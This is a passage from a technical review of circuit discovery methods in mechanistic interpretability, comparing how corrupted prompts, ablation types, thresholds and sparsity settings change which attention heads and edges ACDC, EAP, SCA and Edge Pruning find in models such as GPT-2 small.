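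| Head | Swap, logit difference | Swap, probability | Swap, KL | Noise, logit difference | Noise, probability | Noise, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (duplicate token) | | | | | − | − |
| 3.0 (duplicate token) | | | | + | + | |
| 5.5 (induction) | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 7.9 (S-inhibition) | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 8.6 (S-inhibition) | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | + | + | + | + | | |
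| 9.9 (name mover) | + | + | + | + | | |
| 10.7 (negative name mover) | − | − | − | − | − | − |
| 11.10 (negative name mover) | − | | − | − | − | − |

All nine heads belong to the manual circuit, so neither corruption produced obvious false discoveries. But the two corruptions give different sets of heads under every metric. The Jaccard overlap between the sets is 0.88 for logit difference, 0.63 for KL divergence and 0.44 for probability. Two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0, are missing from all six columns.

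Head 0.10 is the oddest entry because it is a duplicate token head, which should help with the task, but it appears to hurt performance under noise. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention pattern largely disappeared in the noised runs. Because the head is in layer 0, it reads the noised embedding directly, and they suspect that the noise breaks its normal behaviour.

Zhang and Nanda also looked for signs that noise takes the model off distribution, into internal states that ordinary text does not produce. On clean prompts, the name movers give the correct name an average of 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, the pattern is the same, but with the two names' roles exchanged. After noise, the attention splits, with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, which largely control this attention, the logit difference recovered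 completely in the swapped prompts (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about halfway in the noised ones (0.49).

The split in attention is weak evidence, because healthy heads would also be expected to split their attention evenly if the model can no longer tell which name occurs twice. The ordinary "Sally" prompt might well produce the same split. The failed recovery is more persuasive, because restoring the S-inhibition heads should supply the missing information. Running the same test on "Sally" prompts would show whether recovery fails because of the noise or just because the repetition is lost. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative but recommend replacement wherever a suitable token exists.

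The greater-than task supports that advice. Replacing the two-digit starting year with "01" gave five heads under the logit difference, four of which earlier studies had also found. Noise gave eight heads, including only three of those five, and the scores showed little localisation. In the docstring task, heads 3.0 and 3.6 appeared with both corruptions and all three metrics. They move the argument's name to the output and usually had the largest effects, so the results differed mostly in the weaker heads.

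### Choosing which token to corrupt

Zhang and Nanda found the missing name movers when they changed different tokens. They replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones and left the second "John" in place. With logit difference as the metric, they now detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other heads, so they no longer detected the S-inhibition heads. The overlap between these heads and those detected after the swap, under the same metric, is only 0.33.

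A likely reason is that "Mary" no longer occurs in the corrupted prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head steers the name movers' attention away from the subject, but they have no "Mary" to copy. Restoring a name mover supplies the name directly. Noising with the same prompts might well find the S-inhibition heads, since it would remove their signal from a run that still contains "Mary". These lists are therefore not an exact guide to what ACDC or EAP would return, but they show that changing a token can remove a whole stage of the algorithm from the results.

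*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) corrupts logic puzzles in four ways to find heads with different roles. Changing a fact exposes heads that read facts and select premises. One change to the rules exposes heads that match conditions, and another exposes heads that choose a rule. The fourth corruption changes the search order shown in the prompt's worked examples, which exposes heads that follow the search strategy.

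Different corruptions may give much more similar circuits when they remove the same information. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies the protein model ESM-3, which fills in a missing amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in a protein, mainly by using the other copy. The paper compares four ways to corrupt that copy: replacing every amino acid with a chemically similar one, replacing half with very dissimilar ones, shuffling the order, and masking everything. Similar substitutes gave the smallest circuits at any given level of faithfulness. The other circuits contained most of the components of these small ones, though this is more likely for a larger circuit. For example, 83% of the neurons found with similar substitutes were also found with shuffling. Circuits found with one corruption remained about as faithful when tested with another.

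Poorly matched prompts can disrupt circuit discovery much more. *CircuitSteer* (2026) contrasts two sets of prompts, rather than matched pairs, in experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. On a toxicity task, switching the contrast set to general web text while keeping the target prompts fixed reduced the edge overlap to 0.07. The steering vectors (directions added to the model's activations to change its behaviour) built from the circuits still remained fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. On a multiple-choice sycophancy task, discovery failed with general text as the contrast because that text lacked both sycophancy and the multiple-choice format, so the method could not separate the two.

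The clean and corrupted prompts can also be too similar. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, includes paraphrases that leave the answer unchanged. They are useful for testing whether a finished circuit is robust, but they give attribution patching no useful contrast, and the software warns users who try to use them for discovery.

### Causes that a pair misses or merges

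Even a component whose output changes may go undetected. Mueller (2024) explains why in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, using an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it. The bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds neither.

The same thing can happen in a network if two neurons push a third to its ceiling. Suppose

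B = min(1, A₁ + A₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting either neuron leaves B at 1, while corrupting both reduces it to 0. The gradient at the clean prompt is also zero, so plain EAP misses both neurons as well.

A narrow set of prompts can also make different causes look alike. Mueller imagines two neurons that both promote country names, one responding to geographical terms and the other to political terms. If every prompt contains both kinds of term, the neurons may mask each other's effects or appear to do the same thing. Prompts with only one kind of term would separate them. He therefore recommends using more varied data and activating components where they are normally inactive, as well as removing them where they are active.

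Mueller is also concerned about chains of causes. In a network, A can affect B, and B the output, while changing A has little effect on the output. For example, suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not cause the survival, because the hiker would have lived without it. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in the small model Pythia-70M contained a layer-3 feature with no incoming edges. When Mueller used that feature's activation as the metric, he found earlier features that detect numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

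It is uncertain how often redundancy hides causes. Backup heads are a documented case, though they become active only after another head fails. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no one who had shown that components in a large language model are redundant while active together. He notes that effects usually add up, so each component's share can be measured. The problem also comes from intervening on one component at a time, so a better corrupted prompt would not remove it.

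### Circuit discovery without corrupted prompts

A more radical response is to stop using pairs for discovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs take a lot of work to construct and that the resulting circuit depends on the details of their design. They propose Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which looks for what the model's gradients have in common across many clean prompts. SCA uses gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights, whereas EAP uses gradients with respect to activations.

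SCA is a three-stage method that ranks 168 units in GPT-2 small: 144 attention heads, each represented by its value and output weights, and two weight matrices from each of the 12 MLPs. Zhang and colleagues used 100 examples for each task, with five paraphrases of each example.

1. It computes the gradient for each paraphrase and averages the five for each example. Gradient components that depend on the wording tend to cancel, while those that the task requires should remain.

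2. It divides the units into 24 blocks, one for the heads and one for the MLP matrices of each layer. For every block, it arranges the 100 averaged gradients in a matrix and applies singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the gradients' total squared length they account for. If σ_j is the size of the j-th direction, SCA keeps the smallest number r for which

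 (σ₁² + … + σ_r²) / (sum of all σ_j²) ≥ 0.95.

3. It gives each unit u in block B the score

 I(u) = c(B) × s(u).

The consistency c(B) is the length of the average of the block's 100 gradients, after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel. The share s(u) is the sum of the squares of u's entries in the kept directions, divided by the number of weights in u so that large units have no automatic advantage.

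Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings by corrupting progressively more of the top-ranked heads and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared. On nine of twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement and country-capital recall, SCA did about as well as the EAP methods or better. On the other three (gendered pronouns, professions and a price version of greater-than), it needed 20–40 heads to remove about 80% of the effect, compared with 5–15 for EAP-IG. Rankings based only on the size or only on the direction of the same gradients did worse on all twelve tasks, so the decomposition does help.

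The results were weaker in Pythia-160M. SCA matched the EAP methods on six tasks and was slower or more erratic on four. Every method's scores were unusable on the two greater-than tasks because the effect in the denominator was too small.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, SCA's top ten heads all belong to the 26-head manual circuit, as do EAP-IG's, though SCA averaged 9.3 out of ten across three seeds. SCA falls behind further down the ranking, with an average precision of 0.694 compared with 0.86–0.89 for the EAP methods. Average precision is 1 if all 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random order. SCA ranks the name movers very high but tends to miss the induction and duplicate token heads, so a researcher who relied on it alone would see how the model produces the answer more clearly than how it detects the repetition.

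The analyst still influences the circuit when a method uses no corrupted prompts. In a pair, the difference between the prompts defines what matters, whereas SCA uses paraphrases and treats anything that varies among them as noise. Zhang and colleagues generated their paraphrase templates with a language model, then checked and edited them by hand. The number of paraphrases seems to matter little, since the average precision on IOI stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 with 2 to 15 paraphrases per example. Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of the paraphrases' content for further study.

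The loss also contrasts two answers. For IOI, it compares "Mary" with "John". For country-capital recall, the logit difference compares the right country with the answer to a corrupted prompt, such as Turkmenistan with Bhutan, so the loss still depends on the corrupted prompt through its answer.

The 95% cut-off is another choice that could matter more than it appears to. Every direction that SCA keeps gets full weight in s(u), whether it accounts for half of the squared length or 1% of it, so a slightly different cut-off can add or remove minor directions that count as much as the main one. Zhang and colleagues list the cut-off and the grouping of units into blocks among the settings that need more testing.

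SCA can also include heads that the model depends on but that behave the same way on both prompts of a pair, which a method that uses pairs would exclude. Nine heads in layers 0–2 may be examples. They rank high on most of the twelve tasks, and Zhang and colleagues interpret them as general infrastructure. Whether they belong in a circuit for IOI depends on whether the aim is to explain everything the model uses for the task or only what distinguishes it from similar tasks.

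The tests of SCA still use corrupted prompts, since removing a head means replacing its activation with another. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a complement to patching and suggest using it to select components for more targeted experiments with prompt pairs.

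## What difference does the type of ablation make?

There are many ways to test a circuit by ablation, even after the prompts and metric are fixed. Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation experiment on a transformer.

| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads and MLPs, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
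| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, a value from another prompt, noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only specified ones |
| Direction | Corrupt parts of a clean run, or restore parts of a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit, or its complement (everything else) |

They compared seven earlier studies, including those behind the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits, and no two had made the same six choices. Conmy and colleagues differed from the greater-than study in only one of the six, ablating edges instead of whole paths. Other differences are large. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside their circuit with average values during a clean run, whereas Meng and colleagues restored whole layers at chosen tokens of a corrupted run.

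Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a path changes only one complete chain of edges. Ablating paths is the most precise test, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

Direction and set combine into four different tests:

| Starting run | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is right |
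|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupt the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Corrupt the complement | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | The behaviour stays absent |

Researchers test whether a circuit can reproduce the model's output by restoring the circuit in a corrupted run or by corrupting everything outside it. The second test is stricter. Restoring a circuit's nodes also lets their clean outputs reach downstream nodes through edges that aren't in the circuit. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

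### What each replacement value removes

Suppose a head writes a single number. It writes 5 whenever a name should come next, plus 2 if the name is "Mary" or minus 2 if it is "John", so it writes 7 on a "Mary" prompt.

| Ablation | New value | "A name comes next" | Which name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Kept | Mary |
| Zero | 0 | Removed | Removed |
| Mean over equal numbers of both prompts | 5 | Kept | Removed |
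| Resample from a "John" prompt | 3 | Kept | Replaced with John |

Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Mean and resample ablation remove only the part that varies across the prompts. How much mean ablation removes depends on which prompts are averaged. A mean over general web text would also remove most of the signal that a name should come next.

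The replacement value can also disrupt the model itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it a neutral state for a component. In the example, later components have only received 3 or 7 from this head on such prompts, so 0 may disrupt them in ways unrelated to names. The mean of 5 is closer to those values but also never occurs. A resampled value does occur in normal operation, but it can push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

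### The IOI and sports circuits under other ablations

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for the IOI circuit by ablating nodes, replacing their activations with means over ABC prompts. They computed these means from about seven examples per sentence template, and left the circuit's heads intact only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways.

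| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resampled values instead of means | Lower; statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges |
| No distinction between token positions | Consistently lower |
| More ABC prompts in the mean | Steadily higher |

The rise with edge ablation matters most, because Wang and colleagues described the connections in their circuit as well as the heads. Their node test kept every connection between two circuit heads, so it tested a circuit with more connections than they had described. Removing the extra connections raised the logit difference, so on balance they must work against the right answer, and the circuit as described exaggerates the behaviour.

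The toy example probably explains why the number of ABC prompts has an effect. A mean over a handful of prompts still contains some information about the particular names in them, so it acts partly like a resampled value.

These tests all score the same circuit. Miller and colleagues infer that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit, and so a different algorithm, if they had used a different test. That is plausible, since people revise a circuit until it scores well, but re-scoring a finished circuit cannot show that a different test would have changed which circuit they found.

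Resampling had a much larger effect on a circuit for sports facts. Pythia-2.8B must name the sport of a famous athlete, and the score is the share of prompts on which it ranks the right sport first among football, baseball and basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves a score of about 33%, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling the whole model leaves 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the ablated parts push the output toward that sport. The circuit alone also scores 0% when the rest of the model is resampled, but it scores far higher when the rest is mean-ablated.

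A score of 0% shows that the circuit's signal is too weak to overcome a contrary signal from the rest of the model. The circuit may still carry information about the athlete, since overcoming a contrary signal is harder than producing the answer without help from the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues add that the circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the result does not refute them.

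### Two correct circuits for one program

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Their main example, X-Proportion, computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "y, x, z, x, w" the output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4.

The compiled model has two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, but the program uses only the first MLP and the second head. An edge directly from the input to that head carries the tokens and their positions, but the head uses only the positions.

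The edge that gives the head positional information carries the same values in every prompt. Resampling it from another prompt therefore doesn't change the output, so the edge is unnecessary under that ablation. Setting the edge to zero removes the positional information and makes the program fail, which makes the edge essential. The model thus has two correct circuits, one with the edge and one without, depending on the type of ablation.

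Conmy and colleagues used the circuit with the edge as the ground truth while searching with resampled values, and their algorithms appeared to fail. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the ground truth and also changed two of the three algorithms to ablate edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly on this program and on a second compiled program that reverses a list.

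Zero ablation is one of several ways to make the edge count as part of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues also describe randomising the positional information in the corrupted inputs, since resampling otherwise misses components that depend only on position. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether the ablation destroys the positional information.

### ACDC with zeros

Conmy and colleagues also repeated their searches with zeros in place of corrupted activations. On the docstring task, with the same threshold of 0.067, the circuit grew from 98 edges to 177 but performed much worse. Its KL divergence from the full model rose from 0.67 to 3.35, and its mean logit difference fell from 0.32 to −2.9.

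They also repeated their comparison with the known circuits, again scoring it by the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect). The last two rows are the compiled programs.

| Task | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zero | Mask learning, corrupted | Mask learning, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
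| X-Proportion | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| List reversal | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

Zero ablation does worse on all three language tasks and better on both compiled programs. This is partly because the reference circuits for the compiled programs contain the edges that zero ablation requires, while researchers found the language circuits using means or resampled values. A search with zero ablation may score lower for including edges that carry constant information, such as that a name should come next. The docstring run is stronger evidence against zero ablation, because its poor KL divergence does not depend on any reference circuit.

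The induction task gave the opposite result. In it, a two-layer model continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, for example by completing a second "Durs" with "ley" after "Dursley". ACDC and the two other methods tested all found circuits with generally lower KL divergence when they used zeros. Conmy and colleagues could not explain why, but they suggest that some components hurt performance on the task and that zeros disable these more thoroughly.

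A control experiment makes the lower scores less impressive. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the model's weights, which destroyed its ability to do the task, and searched the scrambled copy for circuits that reproduce the original model's output. Ablating with zeros generally gave lower KL divergence there too, so a good score with zeros can come from something other than the mechanism the search is meant to find.

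### Noising, denoising and logic gates

Noising tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether restoring it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and illustrate the difference with logic gates. Suppose components A₁ and A₂ feed into B, and only B feeds into the output. Each A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives the value of B.

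| Rule for B | Clean run | Clean run, A₁ corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run, A₁ restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ AND A₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ OR A₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A₁ + A₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With an AND gate, corrupting either input breaks B, so noising finds both inputs. Restoring one input doesn't restore B while the other stays corrupted, so denoising finds neither. With an OR gate, either input is enough on its own, just as either rock alone would break the bottle in Mueller's example, so noising finds neither input and denoising finds both. Of the three cases, noising and denoising give the same answer only for the sum.

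ACDC behaves a little differently because its deletions accumulate. Corrupting A₁ in the OR gate changes nothing, so ACDC deletes that edge. When it then corrupts A₂, B falls to 0, so it keeps A₂. Visiting them in the opposite order would keep A₁ instead. Conmy and colleagues confirmed in a one-layer toy transformer that ACDC finds only one input to an OR gate, while a gradient-based method found neither.

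Denoising can also miss the earlier steps that a model uses to produce its answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of everything before it.

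Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both noising and denoising. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. They checked these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing a second AND edge added little damage, removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates that ACDC found almost always joined heads with the same function in the manual circuit, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

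They then compared circuits found by noising alone with circuits found by noising and denoising together, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model's performance more, so it had captured more of what the model relies on. The combined circuit also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two runs disagreed on about 22 fewer edges on average with ACDC and 90 fewer with Edge Pruning.

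Faithfulness barely changed, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better. Their theory predicts this, because one input is enough to keep an OR gate working. Edges can also be mislabelled if one circuit is much larger than the other, because ordinary ADDER edges then appear in only one of them. They therefore keep the two circuits the same size, though an edge with a score near the cut-off could presumably still end up in only one circuit by chance.

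Real backup components are seldom perfect OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of a lost component's effect. Noising would still detect the remaining 30%, but a strict threshold could exclude the component.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for a replacement value that removes a component's information and does as little other damage as possible. They distinguish deletion, which is the loss of the component's information about the prompt, from spoofing, which is the harm the new value adds. Spoofing happens either because the new value makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or because it is inconsistent with the other components and produces a state that never occurred in training.

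Their solution is to replace the component with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))].

Here M(x) is the output of the intact model on prompt x, M_A(x, a) is the output when component A has the value a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over the prompts. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

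No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a smaller average loss than the best constant. A random replacement's expected loss is the average of the losses of the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member. This result covers zero, a mean and a value from a randomly chosen prompt. A value from a matched corrupted prompt is an exception because it depends on the clean prompt and may preserve useful information about it.

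On IOI in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP separately. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under random resampling. All four methods remove all the information the component carried about the particular prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other three to spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from matched corrupted prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.83 for mean ablation.

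Circuits also benefit from optimal ablation. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under matched corrupted prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random resampling. The manual circuit also looks much better under optimal ablation. An optimised circuit of the same size improves on it by only 29%, while under the other ablations even smaller optimised circuits improve on it by about 84%.

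However, a circuit with low loss may still explain the model inaccurately. The constants are trained to make the remaining circuit perform well, and Li and Janson concede that the constants might activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity, but backup heads in IOI suggest that it could happen in practice. Some spoofing may also remain, because a component that always gives the model precise information may have no neutral value.

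The best ablation constants depend on which edges are in the circuit, and recomputing them for every candidate circuit would take too long for ACDC or EAP. Mask learning can avoid this by training the constants and the mask together.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried a version that needs less compute, learning the constants separately and then using them in EAP. They scored each method by how far its circuits' faithfulness was from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored 0.03 with corrupted prompts, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with the learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected corrupted prompts to score best because the evaluation also used them. On a model trained to contain a known circuit, they tested whether each method picked out the right edges, with 1 being a perfect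 score. There, corrupted prompts did slightly worse than the other two, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for learned constants.

### Is there a right ablation?

Miller and colleagues see the ablation as part of the task, so they choose it to fit the research question. If a researcher wants an IOI circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, they recommend zero ablation. If the circuit should cover only the choice between names, they recommend mean ablation. X-Proportion is the clearest support for this view. Both of its circuits are exactly right, and researchers could not choose between them by further experiment without first deciding whether tracking positions is part of the task.

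But this can't justify every difference between ablations. Zeros and optimal constants both remove all of a component's information about the prompt, yet zeros typically do about nine times as much damage, and it is hard to name a question about IOI that the extra damage helps to answer. Like zeros, a mean over general text could test for the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, probably with less disruption. So the information to delete depends on the question, but some ablations are worse because deleting it has more side effects.

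The gap between zero and mean ablation seems to depend on how much of the model the researcher ablates. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their importance to school mathematics problems. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference well within the variation between samples. A circuit test, by contrast, replaces almost the whole model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing all the edges outside a circuit reduced accuracy to 2% or less in models with at least 410 million parameters, though zeroing whole components was much less destructive. With means, accuracy across the models ranged from 14% to 68%.

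Zero ablation sometimes gives better results than mean ablation. In *TinySQL* (2025), which studies models that translate English into database queries, circuits found with zero ablation recovered performance much better than random circuits, while circuits found with mean ablation did no better than random ones. The mean-ablation circuits were also smaller, which may account for some of the gap. However, high faithfulness under zero ablation can be misleading. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting Llama models to less common languages, found a comparison set of heads that scored very well on several languages when all other heads were zeroed, but knocking out that set did far less harm than knocking out the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the model had redundant heads, or that zeroing had removed heads that interfered with the task.

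The type of ablation can change a paper's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether circuits work better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. With resample ablation, they had a small but significant advantage on their own band in every model (p ≤ 0.028). The advantage was not significant in any model with mean ablation, and it vanished with zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is uninformative for the larger models because their circuits collapsed, but the circuits still worked under mean ablation. The paper therefore attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to specialisation.

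## How do thresholds, sparsity weights and scoring settings change the circuit?

The prompts, metric and ablation determine what an edge score measures, while other settings determine how the scores become a circuit. These settings include the threshold or penalty that controls the circuit's size, the order in which an algorithm tests edges, and how it estimates and combines their effects. They can change most of the edges in a small circuit.

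### Three ways to set the size

In ACDC, the threshold τ limits how much damage one deletion may do, which determines the size of the circuit. Useful thresholds vary widely between tasks. Conmy and colleagues used values from about 0.004, for a large IOI circuit, to 0.56, for an induction circuit in a two-layer model.

The threshold applies to one deletion at a time, so it hardly limits the total damage. The KL divergence of the final circuit is the sum of the changes along the way:

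D(G ‖ H_final) = Σ (change at each deletion) < n × τ,

where n is the number of deletions. The 34-edge docstring circuit came from 1,343 deletions at a threshold of 0.095, which allows a KL divergence of up to 128. The actual value was 1.2, but the researcher has to measure the finished circuit to know that.

In EAP, the researcher chooses how many edges to keep, and the resulting circuits are nested, since the top 200 edges include the top 100. ACDC circuits are not always nested, because each deletion can change the effects of the edges tested after it.

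Mask learning uses either a sparsity weight, which penalises every edge or node kept, or a target for the share removed. Conmy and colleagues ran subnetwork probing with 32 sparsity weights between 0.01 and 250 to get circuits of many sizes.

Circuits of equal size from different methods can differ greatly in quality. Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on IOI prompts with 30 sentence templates, keeping about 3.4% of the edges. With 200 examples for discovery, the KL divergence was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Only Edge Pruning did better than choosing between the two names at random, which would give about 0.69.

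### Two edges that carry the same signal

The threshold and the order in which ACDC visits edges together determine which inputs to an OR gate it keeps. Suppose that removing input edge A or B alone raises the KL divergence from 0 to 0.01, and removing both raises it to 0.60 (invented numbers). The table lists the edges ACDC keeps.

| Threshold | A visited first | B visited first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | A and B | A and B |
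| 0.05 | B | A |
| 0.7 | Neither | Neither |

In the middle row, the last edge visited stays because deleting it too would add 0.59. The two possible circuits are equally faithful but share no edges. EAP would give A and B the same score, so it would normally keep both or drop both.

By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. If heads 9.6 and 9.9 carried the same signal, it would remove 9.9 first and then keep 9.6. The head numbers are arbitrary, since swapping two heads in the same layer doesn't change the model's behaviour. For the induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by visiting the heads within each layer in the opposite order.

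### Parts that cancel

One-at-a-time pruning can also keep too much. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove this with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden units. Two of the units compute ReLU(x), which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the third passes x on unchanged. The output is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x = x.

Removing a unit sets it to zero, and a circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the network for every x from 0 to 1.

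| Units removed | Output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | Yes |
| First ReLU | 0 | No |
| Second ReLU | 2x | No |
| Plain x | 0 | No |
| Both ReLUs | x | Yes |

Removing any one of the three units breaks the function, so an algorithm that tests one unit at a time keeps all three, whatever the order and however often it repeats the search. The plain x alone would be enough, but the algorithm never finds that circuit. The first ReLU alone would also be enough, because ReLU(x) equals x on this range, though negative inputs would distinguish the two. Hadad and colleagues construct infinitely many such networks by adding more cancelling pairs.

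ACDC deletes a unit if doing so raises the metric by less than τ, but this tolerance doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the metric is the mean squared error over the range, any first deletion raises it by 1/3, so ACDC keeps everything when τ is below 1/3. When τ is 0.5, the result depends on the order in which ACDC tests the units. Of the six possible orders, four delete all three units, one leaves the plain x and one leaves the first ReLU.

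Hadad and colleagues call a circuit locally minimal if removing any one part breaks it, and subset-minimal if removing any group of parts breaks it. They prove that greedy pruning finds a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The example violates this condition because the plain x is faithful alone, but adding the first ReLU changes the output to 2x.

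Language models can also violate monotonicity. Adding a name mover to an IOI circuit without the negative name movers that normally offset it can push the logit difference above the full model's. It is unclear how often this makes greedy pruning miss a much smaller circuit. In tests on image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues found that greedy pruning sometimes reached a lower bound on the smallest possible circuit size, but they used a faithfulness criterion designed to be monotonic.

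### The loss in mask learning

Mask learning can remove a cancelling pair because it adjusts all the masks together. With masks z₁, z₂ and z₃ on the three units, the output for positive x is

(z₁ − z₂ + z₃) x.

Training can lower z₁ and z₂ together without changing this output, which reduces the size penalty at no cost in faithfulness.

In its simplest form, the loss is

loss = KL + λ × (number of edges kept),

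with a smooth substitute for the count during training, since the masks can take values between 0 and 1. The sparsity weight λ is the price of an edge. Keeping an edge is worthwhile if removing it would raise the KL divergence by more than λ, given the rest of the circuit. A higher λ therefore gives a smaller and usually less faithful circuit.

Edge Pruning uses a target instead of a fixed price:

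loss = KL + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Here s is the current sparsity, the share of edges removed, and t is the target. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the pressure to remove edges grows while s is below t. In the GPT-2 experiments, Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps and raised t gradually over the first 2,500. Training usually settles slightly below the target, so although sparsity cannot exceed 1, they recommend setting the final t above 1 to get very sparse circuits.

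Bhaskar and colleagues also masked whole nodes, because training with edge masks alone had difficulty reaching high sparsity. An edge stays only if its own mask and its source node's mask are both on. They chose the node sparsity targets after a few pilot runs and expect a systematic search to improve the results. They set the final mask cut-off so that the share of masks kept matched the average mask value, which usually put it between 0.2 and 0.8.

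It can be hard to choose how strongly to push for a smaller circuit. On the compiled list-reversal program, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to push too little or too much. They solved this by training for 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for X-Proportion, and then recovered the known circuit perfectly.

One test of the effect of starting values ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks: IOI, greater-than and gendered pronouns. Sparsity and KL divergence were almost the same for every seed, but the overlap (intersection over union) between pairs of circuits was mostly 0.5 to 0.7. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 67–82% of their edges.

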